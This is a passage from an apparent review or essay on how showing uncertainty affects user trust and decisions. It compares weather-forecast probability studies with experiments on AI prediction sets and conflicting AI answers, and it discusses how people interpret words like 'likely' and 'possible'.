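People may not react to an unlikely alternative even when they are shown its probability. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes an experiment that compared maps of tornado probability with an ordinary warning area. The probability maps made people more concerned and more likely to take shelter or protect themselves in other ways where the chance of a tornado was above 60%. Where it was below 40%, people responded about the same as they did to the ordinary warning. A display of possible scans might have the same weakness, since a dangerous condition can matter even at a probability of 5%.

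Cresswell et al. and Zhang et al. gave people lists of labels, which are much easier to compare than several reconstructions of the same scan. Their participants were also not radiologists or face examiners, who might notice differences that other people miss or be more willing to overrule a program.

### The effect on trust

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports experiments in which people trusted weather forecasts more, and made better decisions, when the forecasts included a numerical probability or range. Including these numbers also reduced the loss of trust when a forecast turned out to be wrong. These benefits held for people with and without a college education. Developers may worry that users will lose confidence in a system that presents several possibilities, but these results suggest the opposite for weather forecasts.

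Results for AI are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people reported more trust in prediction sets than in single labels, but it had only 15 people per group. In their own experiment, they asked people how much they would pay, up to 8 dollars, to keep the display they had used. People offered roughly the same amount for each kind of display, and if anything slightly undervalued the prediction sets. In the Nobel experiment, conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI.

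The difference may come from what people think the uncertainty means. People know that tomorrow's temperature is hard to predict, so a range looks like honest information about the weather. Two passages that name different countries look like a mistake, because the number of Nobel prizes is on record. No experiment here compared the two explanations directly. If this one is right, a system could lose less trust by giving the reason for its doubt, for example that the scan didn't record the detail or that three films have the same title.

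Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because an AI that names Germany in one passage and the UK in the next is unreliable on that question. The loss of trust would be a problem if it made people reject the AI's answers on questions where it is accurate, but the Nobel experiment couldn't test this because it included only one question.

The wording of the uncertainty also matters. Studies in the same review found that people take "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, while their readings of "possible" cluster at about 5% and about 55%. Two people who read that a lesion is "possible" could therefore understand the risk very differently. A figure such as 5% leaves much less room for disagreement.
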